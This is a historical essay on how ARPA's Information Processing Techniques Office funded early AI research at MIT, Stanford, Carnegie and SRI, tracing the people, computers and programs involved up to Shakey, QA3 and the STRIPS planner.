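# Project MAC and ARPA's other AI centres: Stanford, Carnegie and SRI

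## One office and four research groups, 1956 to 1966

Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, became a research field in the United States in the second half of the 1950s. For the first few years, universities, foundations, companies and the armed services funded it with modest sums. From 1962 one office in the Pentagon, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), paid for most of it. IPTO was part of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department had founded in 1958. Its AI money went mainly to four places: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford University, the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation distinct from the university's own AI laboratory. Much of the history depends on interviews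 the researchers gave twenty-five years or more later, and they sometimes remembered dates differently.

### The founders

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a working program first. In the early 1950s Newell worked on simulations of an air defence centre at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's think tank in California. In Norberg's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Newell described crews of 20 to 30 people who sat before simulated radar pictures eight hours a day, for up to a month, while psychologists watched how they coped with more and more aircraft. Newell and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw had to produce the pictures, so they learned to use computing equipment for something other than arithmetic. In November 1954 Newell heard Oliver Selfridge, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describe a small pattern-recognition program. He left convinced that a computer could process symbols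 of any kind and adapt as it went, and he compared the moment to a religious conversion.

Simon taught at Carnegie's business school and had consulted for RAND since 1951. Newell moved to Pittsburgh to work with him. The two wrote the Logic Theorist with Shaw, and by the summer of 1956 it could prove theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, notes that many regard the Logic Theorist as the first successful AI program.

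The two men's programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search but may fail. If a proof takes ten steps and ten moves are open at each one, a machine that tries everything must check ten billion sequences. A rule that keeps only the two most promising moves at each step leaves 1,024, but it may discard a move the proof needs. Newell and Simon built their next program, the General Problem Solver of 1957, on the same principle. Their colleagues at the business school applied such methods to management problems under the name "heuristic programming". IPTO later adopted that phrase for one of its research areas, and Newell was almost sure it had come from Carnegie.

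John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, both mathematicians by training, helped organise the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where "artificial intelligence" became the field's name. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the workshop. Soon afterwards, McCarthy and Minsky were running an AI project together at MIT. The National Research Council dates the project's start to September 1957, while Minsky told the Academy of Achievement that it began around 1958. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a history drafted by MIT students, gives 1959.

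There are also two accounts of the founding bargain. McCarthy remembered a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who directed MIT's military-funded Research Laboratory of Electronics. Wiesner gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", and in return they supervised some of the laboratory's six mathematics students. Joel Moses, an MIT computer scientist, told the student historians in 2001 that the pair had met the director in a corridor, asked for $50,000 and got it. Both accounts may be true, since the programmers had to be paid, but McCarthy was one of the two men who made the request, and Moses was speaking more than forty years later.

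SRI came to AI from electronics. Nils Nilsson (1984) recalled in *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center* that Charles Rosen arrived at SRI in 1957, organised an Applied Physics Laboratory and grew interested in "learning machines", which adjust themselves with experience instead of following a fixed program. Nilsson joined in 1961 and soon headed the Learning Machine Group.

These early projects were all small. In Aspray's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), McCarthy said he thought the ones at IBM, Lincoln Laboratory and Argonne National Laboratory were smaller than those ARPA later paid for, since they were mostly two or three people without a computer of their own. By his account, IBM turned against AI altogether in 1959. Carnegie's computer was an IBM 650 in the business school's basement that the whole campus could use. Newell and Simon had Air Force and Navy funds and a foundation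 grant that Newell put at $40,000, and RAND paid $800 a month so that Newell could reach Shaw by teletype from his apartment. Newell insisted that he never felt short of money in those years, though he conceded that he had never tried to do anything as expensive as building a computer.

### Licklider's office

IPTO grew out of the Kennedy administration's desire for better "command and control" systems, which commanders use to learn what is happening, decide what to do and direct their forces. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, traces the office to June 1961, when the Defense Department's research directorate assigned ARPA to develop such systems. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked at MIT and at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), arrived to run the office in 1962.

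According to the National Research Council, Licklider argued in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would depend on it. He could have had in mind tasks like those of Newell's old air defence crews, who had to pick out hostile aircraft from a crowded screen, track them and decide when to send up fighters. A machine that recognised patterns or worked out plans could have done some of this work. IPTO supported research on problem solving, natural language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and "intelligent automata". These topics fit Licklider's argument, but they were also broad enough to include nearly anything an AI researcher wanted to do.

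His other great interest was time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, each through a terminal. In the 1950s most users of a large machine handed a deck of punched cards to an operator, who ran it in a batch with other people's jobs and returned the results hours later. A time-sharing system switches the processor rapidly among its users, so that each seems to have the machine to himself. AI researchers especially needed this because they wrote long experimental programs and had to find their mistakes by trial. Jerome Saltzer of MIT told Chiou and colleagues that such work needed "a dozen interactions an hour rather than one a day". McCarthy had been pressing for time-sharing at MIT since before IPTO existed, and he believed that Licklider had picked up some of the idea from him at BBN.

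Even here, the office's spending only loosely matched its purpose. Kita points out that command and control required people to work with computers through graphics, which the early time-sharing systems could not support.

Licklider also wanted the people he funded to know one another. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes an interview in which he described getting "our gang" together at computer society meetings, with talk late into the night and some drinking. His office had enough money to support a sizeable group. Norberg, who was studying its history, told Newell that the office began with about $9 million and had at most $18 million in 1965.

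### Four ways to get paid

Project MAC at MIT, which IPTO funded from 1963, was the biggest single undertaking. It existed chiefly to build and spread time-sharing, and Minsky's AI group joined it. McCarthy had heard that Licklider virtually forced the project on MIT. Robert Fano, its first director, described a more mutual decision, and McCarthy, who had left by then, allowed that Fano might be right. The National Research Council puts the project's budget at $2.3 million a year, of which roughly a third, or about $770,000, went to AI with few specific objectives. Chiou and colleagues also put the AI share at a third. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give the same numbers but took them from the National Research Council.

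As Newell reconstructed it in 1991, Carnegie got its first grant by writing one letter. Licklider had $300,000 of year-end money and six weeks to spend it. He knew Bert Green, a psychologist at Lincoln Laboratory who had led the work on BASEBALL, an early question-answering program. Carnegie had brought Green in to head its psychology department. Licklider wrote to him, in Newell's paraphrase, "write me a letter and I'll give you this $300,000". Carnegie replied with a letter that contained little beyond a mention of research in information processing. At the time, Newell did not know Licklider and had never heard of ARPA.

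The money went to an interdisciplinary graduate programme of perhaps 15 students who had their desks in the computation centre. Newell and the centre's director, Alan Perlis, became its principal investigators, the researchers who answer to the funder. How long the $300,000 had to last is uncertain. Newell said he believed it was a five-year award, but he also remembered having to write a proposal for the next round about a year later. Norberg thought the sum might be the first instalment of a grant of more than $1 million. Over one year, $300,000 would have transformed a programme of that size, but over five it would have come to $60,000 a year, not far above the old foundation grant.

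Newell said that Carnegie used ARPA's money to pay salaries and support students, and that nobody had sat down to plan anything new. At some point in the 1960s ARPA and Carnegie stopped trying to work out which supplies belonged to whom and split the computation centre's budget, with ARPA paying 55 per cent and Carnegie 45. Newell and Simon had a second federal funder, the National Institute of Mental Health, whose grant Newell remembered as $300,000 to $350,000 a year for seven or eight years. McCarthy, by contrast, said that in those days he had asked only ARPA for AI money.

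Newell believed that Licklider decided in 1964 to create "centres of excellence", places that IPTO would support for their general quality rather than for a particular result. Newell wrote Carnegie's proposal, which covered all of computer science, not just AI. As far as he could recall, the new status brought "the greatest of all funding arrangements that I ever heard of". If Carnegie held commitments for 1965, 1966 and 1967, ARPA would add 1968 when 1965 ended, so that three years of money always lay ahead. Each annual application dealt only with the new third year and needed almost no detail, since nobody can say much about research three years away. The arrangement lasted until the Vietnam War squeezed the budget. Norberg had seen ARPA files about making Carnegie such a centre, which is evidence that the policy existed, but the three-year terms depend on Newell's memory.

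The National Research Council has since applied "centre of excellence" to all four groups, while McCarthy remembered it as ARPA's label for Carnegie in particular. His own contract at Stanford was for AI only. He had to build a time-sharing system to do this work, but he had no charter to research time-sharing itself.

McCarthy had left MIT in frustration over time-sharing. The administration had stalled on a new computer and then asked him for another study of the demand. He compared this to asking ditchdiggers whether they needed steam shovels. He dated his arrival at Stanford to the autumn of 1962. The National Research Council gives 1963, perhaps because it was referring to the laboratory he created there, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project, which counted its ARPA spending from 15 June 1963.

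That first contract was small, and Licklider had not wanted to give it because he felt that he and McCarthy had been too close at BBN. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider didn't do so, but he eventually funded the work. McCarthy started with a minimal PDP-1, a small computer that its maker, the Digital Equipment Corporation, had more or less given him. He soon wanted a machine with far more memory, which he estimated would cost about thirty years of one person's salary.

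McCarthy recalled making the larger request only after Ivan Sutherland had replaced Licklider at IPTO. *Proposal for Expansion of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, 1965), held in the Stanford archives and dated March 1965, is consistent with his account. Edward Feigenbaum, who moved to Stanford that year, was a contributor. In 1965 IPTO raised Stanford's allocation enough to pay for better computers and five major team projects. McCarthy recalled that ARPA never gave him all the money he asked for, but also never told him what to leave out. He went to Washington as rarely as he could and preferred to "get the money by mail order".

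Newell also described a funder that left people alone. He first said that Carnegie had received no technical direction in the 1960s, but then said that there must have been conversations. He recalled Licklider pushing the System Development Corporation, a RAND offshoot, quite hard over its time-sharing system. AI researchers seem to have had real freedom, with less given to projects where Licklider had a definite machine in mind.

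SRI had to sell its programme, and it first approached a different office, the Defense Department's research directorate, which had given ARPA its command-and-control task. On 29 April 1964 it sent the directorate a proposal by Nilsson (1964), *Research in Intelligent Automata*. The proposal drew on a study group led by Rosen, with members from across SRI's engineering division. The group defined an automaton as intelligent if it performed acceptably a task that normally needs more or less continuous human control. It then sorted tasks by difficulty. Machines could already fly drones on a set course or prove theorems in plane geometry. Executive decisions, poetry and physical theories were left to later generations. The programme would aim at tasks in between, including spoken commands in a restricted vocabulary, city-wide traffic control, championship chess learned from the rules, and unmanned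 vehicles.

The authors explicitly described military uses. The vehicles included submarine patrol craft and tank-like machines that would gather information in hostile surroundings, and the authors likened the problem of combining signals from several senses to antisubmarine warfare. They planned three years of research on basic problems with laboratory apparatus, then scaled simulations of chosen applications, then a prototype. The first phase would include a mobile machine that pursued goals and learned in a changing environment.

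Work started almost two years later. SRI's records date the automaton project to March 1966, with funding until 5 October 1968, and the group soon committed itself to a robot, Shakey. The project's official aim was still an automaton that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment, which was very close to the tank-like patrol vehicle of 1964.

SRI's choice of addressee is relevant to an uncertain claim about MIT's early AI funding. Norberg told Newell that in 1965 Ruth Davis, a Defense Department official, had set up an automata project in her own office, outside ARPA, to develop sensing for military systems. He said that Sutherland, Newell and others had advised on it, and that some early money for AI at MIT came from this project rather than IPTO. Norberg was working from documents, but he named no sum, and Newell remembered nothing of the matter. The timing is also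 unclear, because Norberg placed the payments when the AI group was splitting off from Project MAC, and Chiou and colleagues date the formal split to 1970. The SRI proposal makes it more plausible that a Pentagon office outside IPTO might have funded automata research, but it is not evidence that MIT received any money, and Norberg is the only source for that claim.

Even the sums with dates are hard to compare. Stanford's $9.2 million averages $920,000 a year, but the project started small and grew, so the average overstates its funding in the first years. Blank cells mean that no figure has been found.

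| Centre | Sum | Years | Work covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | $50,000 | About 1958 | Starting the AI project, before ARPA money | Moses, in Chiou and colleagues |
| MIT | About $770,000 a year | Project MAC period, from 1963; exact years unclear | AI research within Project MAC | National Research Council |
| Carnegie | $300,000 | From 1962; one year or as many as five | Research in information processing | Newell, in Norberg |
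| Stanford | | First contract, about 1963 | AI research | McCarthy, in Aspray |
| Stanford | $9.2 million | Ten years from 15 June 1963 | The whole AI project | Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project |
| SRI | | March 1966 to October 1968 | Automaton project | SRI |

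## Machines, people and research styles, 1963 to 1970

Newell told Norberg in June 1991 that the groups ARPA paid for were "four AI places, and three AI labs". MIT, Stanford and SRI had laboratories devoted to AI, while Carnegie had a computer science department where some of the staff worked on it. He called Stanford a "pseudo-pod" of MIT, because McCarthy had come from there, and SRI a sort of offshoot of Stanford. Carnegie, by his account, was neither closely tied to the others nor cut off from them. Newell was speaking from Carnegie more than twenty years later, and his description fits the groups' computers better than it fits their people.

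He partly withdrew the remark about SRI as he made it, because Rosen had a different background. Rosen's group was older than McCarthy's laboratory. Nilsson had been at SRI since 1961, though Newell remembered him going there after the Stanford laboratory already existed. The two groups later overlapped. *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (1969), by McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, listed Nilsson among the project's researchers on heuristic search.

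Feigenbaum, who had studied at Carnegie and made his career at Stanford, drew the boundary differently from Newell. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), he said that people without ARPA money saw an "in" group and an "out" group, and that any student of Newell, Simon, Minsky or Fano was in the "in" group. That puts Carnegie at the centre, beside MIT. Both men may be right, because Feigenbaum was talking about who got money and Newell about who shared machines and habits.

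### Lisp, the PDP-6 and an IBM machine

McCarthy brought Lisp to Stanford. He had designed the language at MIT in the late 1950s for programs that handle symbols rather than numbers. Lisp stores data as lists, which can contain other lists, so a program can extend and rearrange a formula or a sentence as it runs. Carnegie already had a list-processing language, IPL. Newell recalled that he had already designed one when McCarthy started talking about the need for such languages one afternoon at IBM, in a summer Newell could no longer date. He said that he, McCarthy and Minsky, who were all the same age, had always been "very cooperative and very competitive".

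MIT and Stanford also bought the same computers, DEC's PDP-6 and then its successor, the PDP-10. The PDP-6 suited Lisp unusually well. A Lisp list is a chain of cells, each holding two addresses, one for an item and one for the next cell. A word of PDP-6 memory had 36 bits, exactly enough for two 18-bit addresses, so each cell fitted into one word. The PDP-10 could run most PDP-6 programs, and researchers at either laboratory could hope to use programs written at the other.

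Newell repeated a belief that AI "took a hit" in the early 1960s because McCarthy and others worked on time-sharing instead. He thought this was true but doubted anyone could measure it. McCarthy and colleagues gave the belief some support in 1969, when they told ARPA that their work on vision and mechanical arms was late partly because they had struggled to get a time-sharing system that could also control equipment in real time.

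Carnegie chose differently in 1965, buying an IBM 360/65 to replace the G-20 it had run since about 1960. Users of the G-20 edited their programs at a terminal and then submitted them to run in a batch. The staff had also considered a Control Data machine, and doubted that they could get a satisfactory time-sharing system working. Newell first told Norberg that DEC's machines had come slightly too late to be candidates, but then remembered that the PDP-6 was already available. He also explained, more convincingly, that Carnegie was buying a computer for the whole university, which paid nearly half of the computation centre's costs. ARPA did not try to influence the decision.

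The choice mattered because programs of the period depended on a particular processor's instructions and operating system, so they rarely moved easily between makes of computer. Somebody at Carnegie who wanted a program from Stanford might have had to rewrite much of it. The centres' interests also differed. As Newell remembered it, nobody at MIT or Stanford cared about management science, psychology or Perlis's research on programming.

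### What counted as a good program

The General Problem Solver, which predated ARPA funding, shows what Carnegie was trying to do. Newell said that he and Simon always had "the psychology uppermost". They wanted a program that solved problems the way people do, and they thought people often used means-ends analysis, in which the solver finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then chooses an action that reduces it.

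They tried the program on exercises in symbolic logic, in which the solver turns one expression into another using a fixed set of rules. For example, the starting expression might be "R and (if not P then Q)" and the goal "(Q or P) and R".

1. The program compares the two and finds R on the wrong side. It looks up this kind of difference in a table, which lists a rule for swapping the two sides. Applying the rule gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
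2. R now matches, so the program compares what is left. One expression has "if ... then" where the other has "or". The table lists a rule that turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B". Since "not not P" is just P, the result is "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are still in the wrong order. The swapping rule puts them right, and the expression matches the goal.

Here every rule works on the first attempt. When a rule doesn't fit the expression, the program creates a new goal of changing the expression so that the rule fits, and works on that goal by the same method. One goal may therefore lead to several others before the program returns to the original problem.

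The program printed a trace of its goals. In 1961 Newell and Simon published a comparison of one such trace with the transcript of a student who had talked aloud while he worked on the same problem. The student first considered a rule that would remove half of the expression, then realised that he would lose a letter he needed. Next he looked for a way to remove the "if ... then" signs, and found the rule for it. The program's goals followed much the same course, but the program changed the two halves of the expression in turn, while the student changed both at once. The student later decided that he should have changed only the left half, and the program had no equivalent of this.

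A few minutes of one student's work is weak evidence about human thinking in general. Still, the comparison gave Carnegie a test that a program could fail even when it solved the problem. People also had to supply the table. Newell recalled a widely discussed 1962 paper on how the program might learn its own differences, but it came without a running program.

Minsky cared less about this kind of likeness. Norberg, who had interviewed him, understood him to mean that a machine's underlying mechanism need not resemble a person's. Newell accepted that but would not call the early Minsky a technologist, because Minsky had started with neural nets as a way to understand the mind.

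A program by Adolfo Guzman, a student in Project MAC, shows how much an MIT program could do in a small domain. Given a perfect line drawing of a pile of blocks, it used the points where lines met to work out which regions belonged to the same block. Three lines meeting in a Y usually mark the corner of one block, so the program linked each pair of regions around that point. At an arrowhead, it linked the two regions on either side of the shaft. It made no link at a T, which often means that one block hides part of another. The program contained no description of a cube, but it could group the visible faces of one because each pair got one link from the Y in the middle and another from an arrowhead on the outline, and two links were enough to join them.

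McCarthy and colleagues thought this success had done some damage, because it sent other researchers looking for a program that would produce perfect line drawings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense* (1973), a draft in McCarthy's files, complains more broadly about what it calls the "look ma, no hands" school, in which a computer does something no computer has done before and the paper reports the success without drawing any general lesson. The draft names no laboratory, and the charge would be unfair to Guzman, since other researchers extended his analysis of junctions.

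In 1958 McCarthy had proposed his own remedy, which was to write down what a program knows as sentences in a formal language so that it could deduce what to do. In his best-known example, a man at his desk has to get to the airport. The program has sentences stating where the desk, the car and the airport are, where one can walk and where one can drive. It should conclude that the man must walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

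McCarthy and colleagues told ARPA that if a machine's knowledge was stored as sentences, somebody could add a sentence without knowing which ones were already in the memory or how they were arranged, because the right action only had to follow from the whole collection. Common knowledge could also stay in the machine from one problem to the next. They complained that AI researchers usually chose a representation in a hurry and then put all their effort into the search for a solution, so their programs were hard to modify for new kinds of problem. The General Problem Solver was a partial exception, but somebody still had to supply the expressions, rules and table for each new subject. The Stanford group admitted that each sentence had to carry much of its own context, which would make the collection very bulky, and they thought sentences were clearly unsuitable for visual information.

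Meanwhile the same ARPA contract supported Dendral, which relied on specialised knowledge instead of common sense. Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg led the work. Dendral was designed to identify the structure of an organic molecule from the output of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the fragments. The program generated possible structures, used chemists' rules to discard the implausible ones, predicted the fragments that the rest should produce, and compared these predictions with the measurements.

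Feigenbaum remembered Dendral as a small effort in the 1960s, with few students or programmers, though it needed a lot of time on McCarthy's PDP-6. He told Aspray that it reached world-class performance on problems that only people with doctorates solve. He was praising his own program, but even a more modest claim would go well beyond what anyone had achieved with McCarthy's sentences. However, Dendral's rules about organic compounds couldn't help a machine work out how to get to the airport, and McCarthy wanted a machine that could handle both kinds of problem.

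SRI's researchers put their effort into making vision, planning and movement work together in a single robot.

### Laboratories and a common pot

Carnegie had no AI laboratory and, in the 1960s, no research projects in the usual sense. Newell said that neither he nor Perlis believed in such projects. Students got their money from a common fund and worked with whomever they liked. Only three of Newell's own students worked on his research. They joined him on chess programs, and none of the three got their degrees. In 1965, a gift from the Mellon family's foundation included $250,000 a year for research. Newell decided that the computer scientists already had enough and offered the money to the rest of the university.

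He was proud of how well people cooperated under this arrangement, but he told Norberg that "we didn't do very much in the '60s". In hindsight, he would have handled the Mellon money quite differently.

Newell called Stanford's arrangement an organisational disaster. McCarthy's laboratory was independent of the computer science department and stood well away from it. The laboratory was rich and the department was poor, and as far as Newell could see, no money passed between them. He remembered that George Forsythe, who was trying to build up the department, agonised over how to get more out of the university but did not resent McCarthy's success.

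By 1969 the separation was less complete than Newell remembered. McCarthy and colleagues listed three of the department's professors, Robert Floyd, Donald Knuth and Zohar Manna, as researchers on the mathematical theory of computation. This work aimed to produce computer-checked proofs that a program did what its author intended. The laboratory's programme clearly included some of the department's work, though being on the staff list does not prove that ARPA paid a professor's salary.

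### Cameras and mechanical arms

MIT and Stanford came closest to direct competition in their hand-eye projects, which connected a camera and a mechanical arm to a computer. Newell believed that the laboratories had thought of these projects without prompting from ARPA. MIT started earlier. Heinrich Ernst built a computer-controlled hand there for his 1961 doctoral thesis, but it worked by touch and had no camera. In 1966 the MIT AI group assigned its summer workers to build a substantial part of a visual system, a task that proved far too big for one summer.

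Stanford had a complete system for stacking blocks in May 1967. A television camera supplied the picture, and programs on the PDP-6 and PDP-10 traced the edges of the blocks, fitted lines to them and calculated the corner positions. Other programs chose a block, planned a path for the arm and worked out the angle of each joint. McCarthy and colleagues called this first system primitive and said it used many ad hoc solutions.

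A single camera normally cannot distinguish a small block nearby from a large one further away. Robot vision systems of the time relied on the assumption that the block rested on a surface in a known position. The line of sight to each bottom corner meets that surface at one point, which gives the corner's distance.

By 1969 the Stanford group had turned against the usual approach, in which a program found points, then lines, then regions, and finally objects. If it missed a faint edge, the later stages could not recover it. The group wanted a program that could detect when an outline was ambiguous and go back to the picture with a more sensitive test where an edge ought to be. They cited Guzman's program as an example of how the old approach had misled people, but conceded that their own early work had followed it too.

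Stanford's researchers hoped that by 1971 their system would build castles out of simple blocks, perhaps after seeing one or more views of the finished castle. MIT achieved something similar in 1970, when its system looked at a small structure of blocks and built a copy from spare ones. The two groups had nearly the same goal, the same make of computer and the same funder. They were rivals, but they learned from each other, and Stanford's researchers freely cited and criticised MIT's work.

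Work on interaction with the physical world used more of the Stanford project's people and money than any other area, and ten graduate students were working on perception by 1969. Jerome Feldman, whose main concern was the hand-eye system, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie.

### People and programs on the move

Like Feldman, several of Stanford's leading researchers had studied or taught at Carnegie, which makes it hard to see Stanford as an extension of MIT.

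| Person | Move | Date |
|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | MIT to Stanford | Autumn 1962, by his own account |
| Edward Feigenbaum | Carnegie to Berkeley, then Stanford | 1960, then 1 January 1965 |
| Jerome Feldman | Carnegie to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, then Stanford | Doctorate 1964; at Stanford by 1969 |
| Robert Floyd | Carnegie to Stanford | By June 1969 |
| Zohar Manna | Carnegie to Stanford | Doctorate 1968; at Stanford by June 1969 |
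| Raj Reddy | Stanford to Carnegie | 1969 |
| Donald Waterman | Stanford to Carnegie | 1970 |

Feigenbaum told Aspray that he was a junior professor at Berkeley when Licklider came to propose an AI project there. On the same trip Licklider asked Harry Huskey to start work on time-sharing for medium-sized computers, in competition with MIT's work on large ones. Feigenbaum supposed that Newell and Simon had recommended him, and that they were good friends of Licklider's, but he had never checked. Newell remembered not knowing Licklider in 1962, so the friendship is doubtful, at least for that date. When Feigenbaum left for Stanford, his ARPA funding continued without a break.

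Until 1969, most people who moved between Carnegie and Stanford went west. In 1969 Reddy, who had worked on speech and vision at Stanford, moved to Carnegie with a couple of graduate students. They brought SAIL, a programming language with the same name as the Stanford laboratory. Part of its design came from the hand-eye project, where many separate programs had to share one description of the scene. People at Stanford kept developing the language, and some of the work now took place at Carnegie.

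The ARPANET, IPTO's network for connecting its contractors' computers, arrived at almost the same time. Its first four sites, including SRI, were connected by the end of 1969. Newell told Norberg that nobody could separate the network's effect on Carnegie from Reddy's. Reddy's effect is also hard to separate from that of Gordon Bell, who had designed computers for DEC. By Newell's recollection, Bell came to Carnegie in 1968, and he and Reddy together moved the department towards organised projects.

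Lawrence Roberts, who was running IPTO by then, had trouble getting the AI laboratories to use the network. It cost them nothing, but they had their own work to do, and he was unwilling to force them. They took it up gradually. Newell thought the network succeeded because many of the researchers already knew one another and had similar computers, so they could exchange programs as well as messages. For five or six years MIT's machine required no password, and a visitor from anywhere on the network could get into the core of its operating system. Minsky was very proud that strangers had found a paper of his there and copied it without his knowledge. Eventually the security problems became bad enough that ARPA made MIT introduce passwords.

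## How ideas from three centres met in SRI's robot, 1964 to 1973

SRI also drew people from the other centres. Bertram Raphael came from MIT and Richard Fikes from Carnegie, while Cordell Green worked at SRI as he finished a doctorate at Stanford. All three worked on Shakey, the mobile robot that grew out of SRI's 1964 proposal. Their programs for planning its actions combined ideas from the three universities and led to an argument between SRI and MIT about how a machine should store knowledge.

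### The robot and its sponsors

Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers, but no arm. It got its name because the camera shook when it moved. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that it could travel between rooms, push large boxes, and recognise boxes, doorways and the corners of rooms. Its programs planned a series of actions to reach a goal, then turned the plan into movements. The project also produced A*, a method of finding routes that always extends the path with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance left.

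ARPA's money came through contracts supervised first by the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center and then, from October 1969, by NASA. SRI's *Publications* list includes a change to one of the Air Force contracts for "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance". In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), Green acknowledged support from the same contract for his work on automatic proofs.

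Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, reported that work on the first version of the system had ended with demonstrations and a 25-minute film late in 1969. The group then moved to a PDP-10, the kind of computer MIT and Stanford already had, which had four and a half times the main memory of its old machine. Nobody could experiment with the robot during the changeover, so the researchers spent the year redesigning its programs. ARPA was paying for basic research on vision, planning and programming languages, and the robot, a cart that pushed boxes, was the closest the project came to a reconnaissance vehicle.

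### From answering questions to making plans

For his 1964 doctorate at MIT, Raphael had written SIR (Semantic Information Retrieval), a program that answered questions from facts typed in simple English. If a user told it that a nostril is part of a nose, a nose is part of a person and a professor is a person, it could deduce that a nostril is part of a professor. SIR had separate Lisp routines for each relation, such as "part of" or "to the left of", so adding a relation meant writing new routines and often changing old ones. Raphael's thesis therefore sketched a more general system that would use formal logic.

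At SRI, he and Green built question-answering programs of that kind. The best known, Green's QA3, used the same method of deduction for every subject. QA3 was as much Stanford's work as SRI's. McCarthy's project at Stanford issued Green's thesis, *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (1969), as one of its memos, while Green gave SRI as his address in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*. Nilsson, looking back from SRI in 1984, wrote that visiting doctoral students, mainly from Stanford, had played a prominent part in the group's achievements.

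QA3 used resolution, a single rule of inference that J. Alan Robinson had published in 1965. The rule derives "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P, or R", because P and "not P" cannot both be true. It can also fill in variables to make two statements match. To prove a statement, the program assumes it is false and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

Green realised that such a proof could produce a plan. Suppose that a box is in room A, the robot is in room B, and the robot has to get the box into room B. The program needs the two starting positions and two rules:

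- If the robot is in one room and goes to another, it will then be in the other room.
- If the robot and the box are in the same room and the robot pushes the box to another room, the box will then be in the other room.

Following McCarthy, Green gave every state of the world a name. For example, go(B, A, start) is the state that results if the robot goes from B to A at the start. The program tries to prove that the box is in B in some state.

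1. It assumes the opposite, that the box is not in B in any state. Green attached an empty slot to this assumption, to hold the name of any state that contradicts it.
2. A push from some room x to B would put the box in B. The assumption can therefore hold only if the robot and the box are never together in such a room. The slot now contains a push from x to B, after some earlier state.
3. The robot starts in B and could go to x. If the assumption is true, the box must not be in x when the robot arrives. The slot now contains a trip from B to x, followed by the push.
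4. The box was in A at the start. If it is still there when the robot arrives, setting x to A produces a contradiction.

The slot then contains push(A, B, go(B, A, start)). Read from the inside out, this expression describes the robot going from B to A and then pushing the box from A to B. The program needs no separate planning method, because finding the proof also fills in the actions.

QA3 also solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The method was general, but somebody still had to find a description of the puzzle that suited it. Several people wrote descriptions for QA3, and Green reported that many of them led to no solution. With a well-chosen description of the three-disc version, QA3 generated 98 logical statements and kept only 25.

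### What stays the same

The fourth step of the proof works only if the box is still in A. Neither of the two rules implies this, though people take it for granted. The rule for going describes only the robot's new position, so QA3 cannot show where the box is after the robot moves. The proof stops there unless somebody adds a third rule, that the box stays where it is when the robot goes to another room.

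A richer world needs many more rules of this kind. Going from room to room also leaves the light switch as it was, and pushing a box doesn't change which rooms the doors connect. With 10 actions and 20 properties, there are 200 combinations, and each may need its own statement. The actual number of statements will be lower, because some actions do change some properties and a general rule can cover several cases. Green credited McCarthy with naming this difficulty the "frame problem".

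Even with the statements written, the program had to re-establish every unchanged fact after every action, as Raphael (1970) pointed out in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*. If a four-step plan relied on a fact from the beginning, the proof might have to carry that fact through all four steps.

The statements could also be wrong. Green's rule for pushing was that every object except the one being pushed stayed where it was, but he noted that a moving box might knock into another. He also expected boxes to slip, because Shakey had no grip on them. He suggested that the robot back up after each push, look at where the box had ended up and plan again if necessary.

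### STRIPS

Fikes arrived at SRI from Carnegie in 1969, "steeped in a GPS-based heuristic problem solving tradition", as he and Nilsson put it in 1993. GPS, the General Problem Solver, used means-ends analysis. Nilsson and his colleagues had been working with logic. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a planner they were still programming, which combined the two approaches.

Fikes and Nilsson thought Green's system suffered because it searched for actions and for logical consequences at the same time. STRIPS separated the two tasks, using a later version of QA3 to work out what was true in one state of the world and a search in the style of the General Problem Solver to choose actions that led to another state.

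It dealt with unchanged facts by a convention. Each action had a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, and everything else stayed as it was. For the box task, two descriptions are enough:

| Action | Facts it requires | Facts it deletes | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from x to y | Robot in x | Robot in x | Robot in y |
| Push the box from x to y | Robot in x; box in x | Robot in x; box in x | Robot in y; box in y |

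With 10 actions, there would be 10 such descriptions instead of up to 200 separate statements about what does not change.

STRIPS first tries to prove from the current facts that the box is in B. The proof fails, and the program treats the unfinished part as the difference between the present state and the goal. It looks for an action that would add the missing fact and finds pushing the box from A to B. This action requires both the robot and the box to be in A. The box is already there, so getting the robot to A becomes the new goal. Going from B to A achieves that goal, and the robot can do it because it is in B.

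The program now applies the trip to its list of facts, deleting "robot in B" and adding "robot in A". "Box in A" remains because the trip does not delete it. The program can then apply the push, which puts the box in B. STRIPS compared the unfinished proof directly with the lists of added facts, so it did not need a table of differences like the General Problem Solver's.

The lists also saved memory. Raphael estimated that a simple robot task might involve a tree of about 1,000 possible states with 1,000 facts in each. Describing every state in full would mean storing a million facts, but a typical action might change only three facts. STRIPS kept one shared collection of facts and recorded how each state differed from the first.

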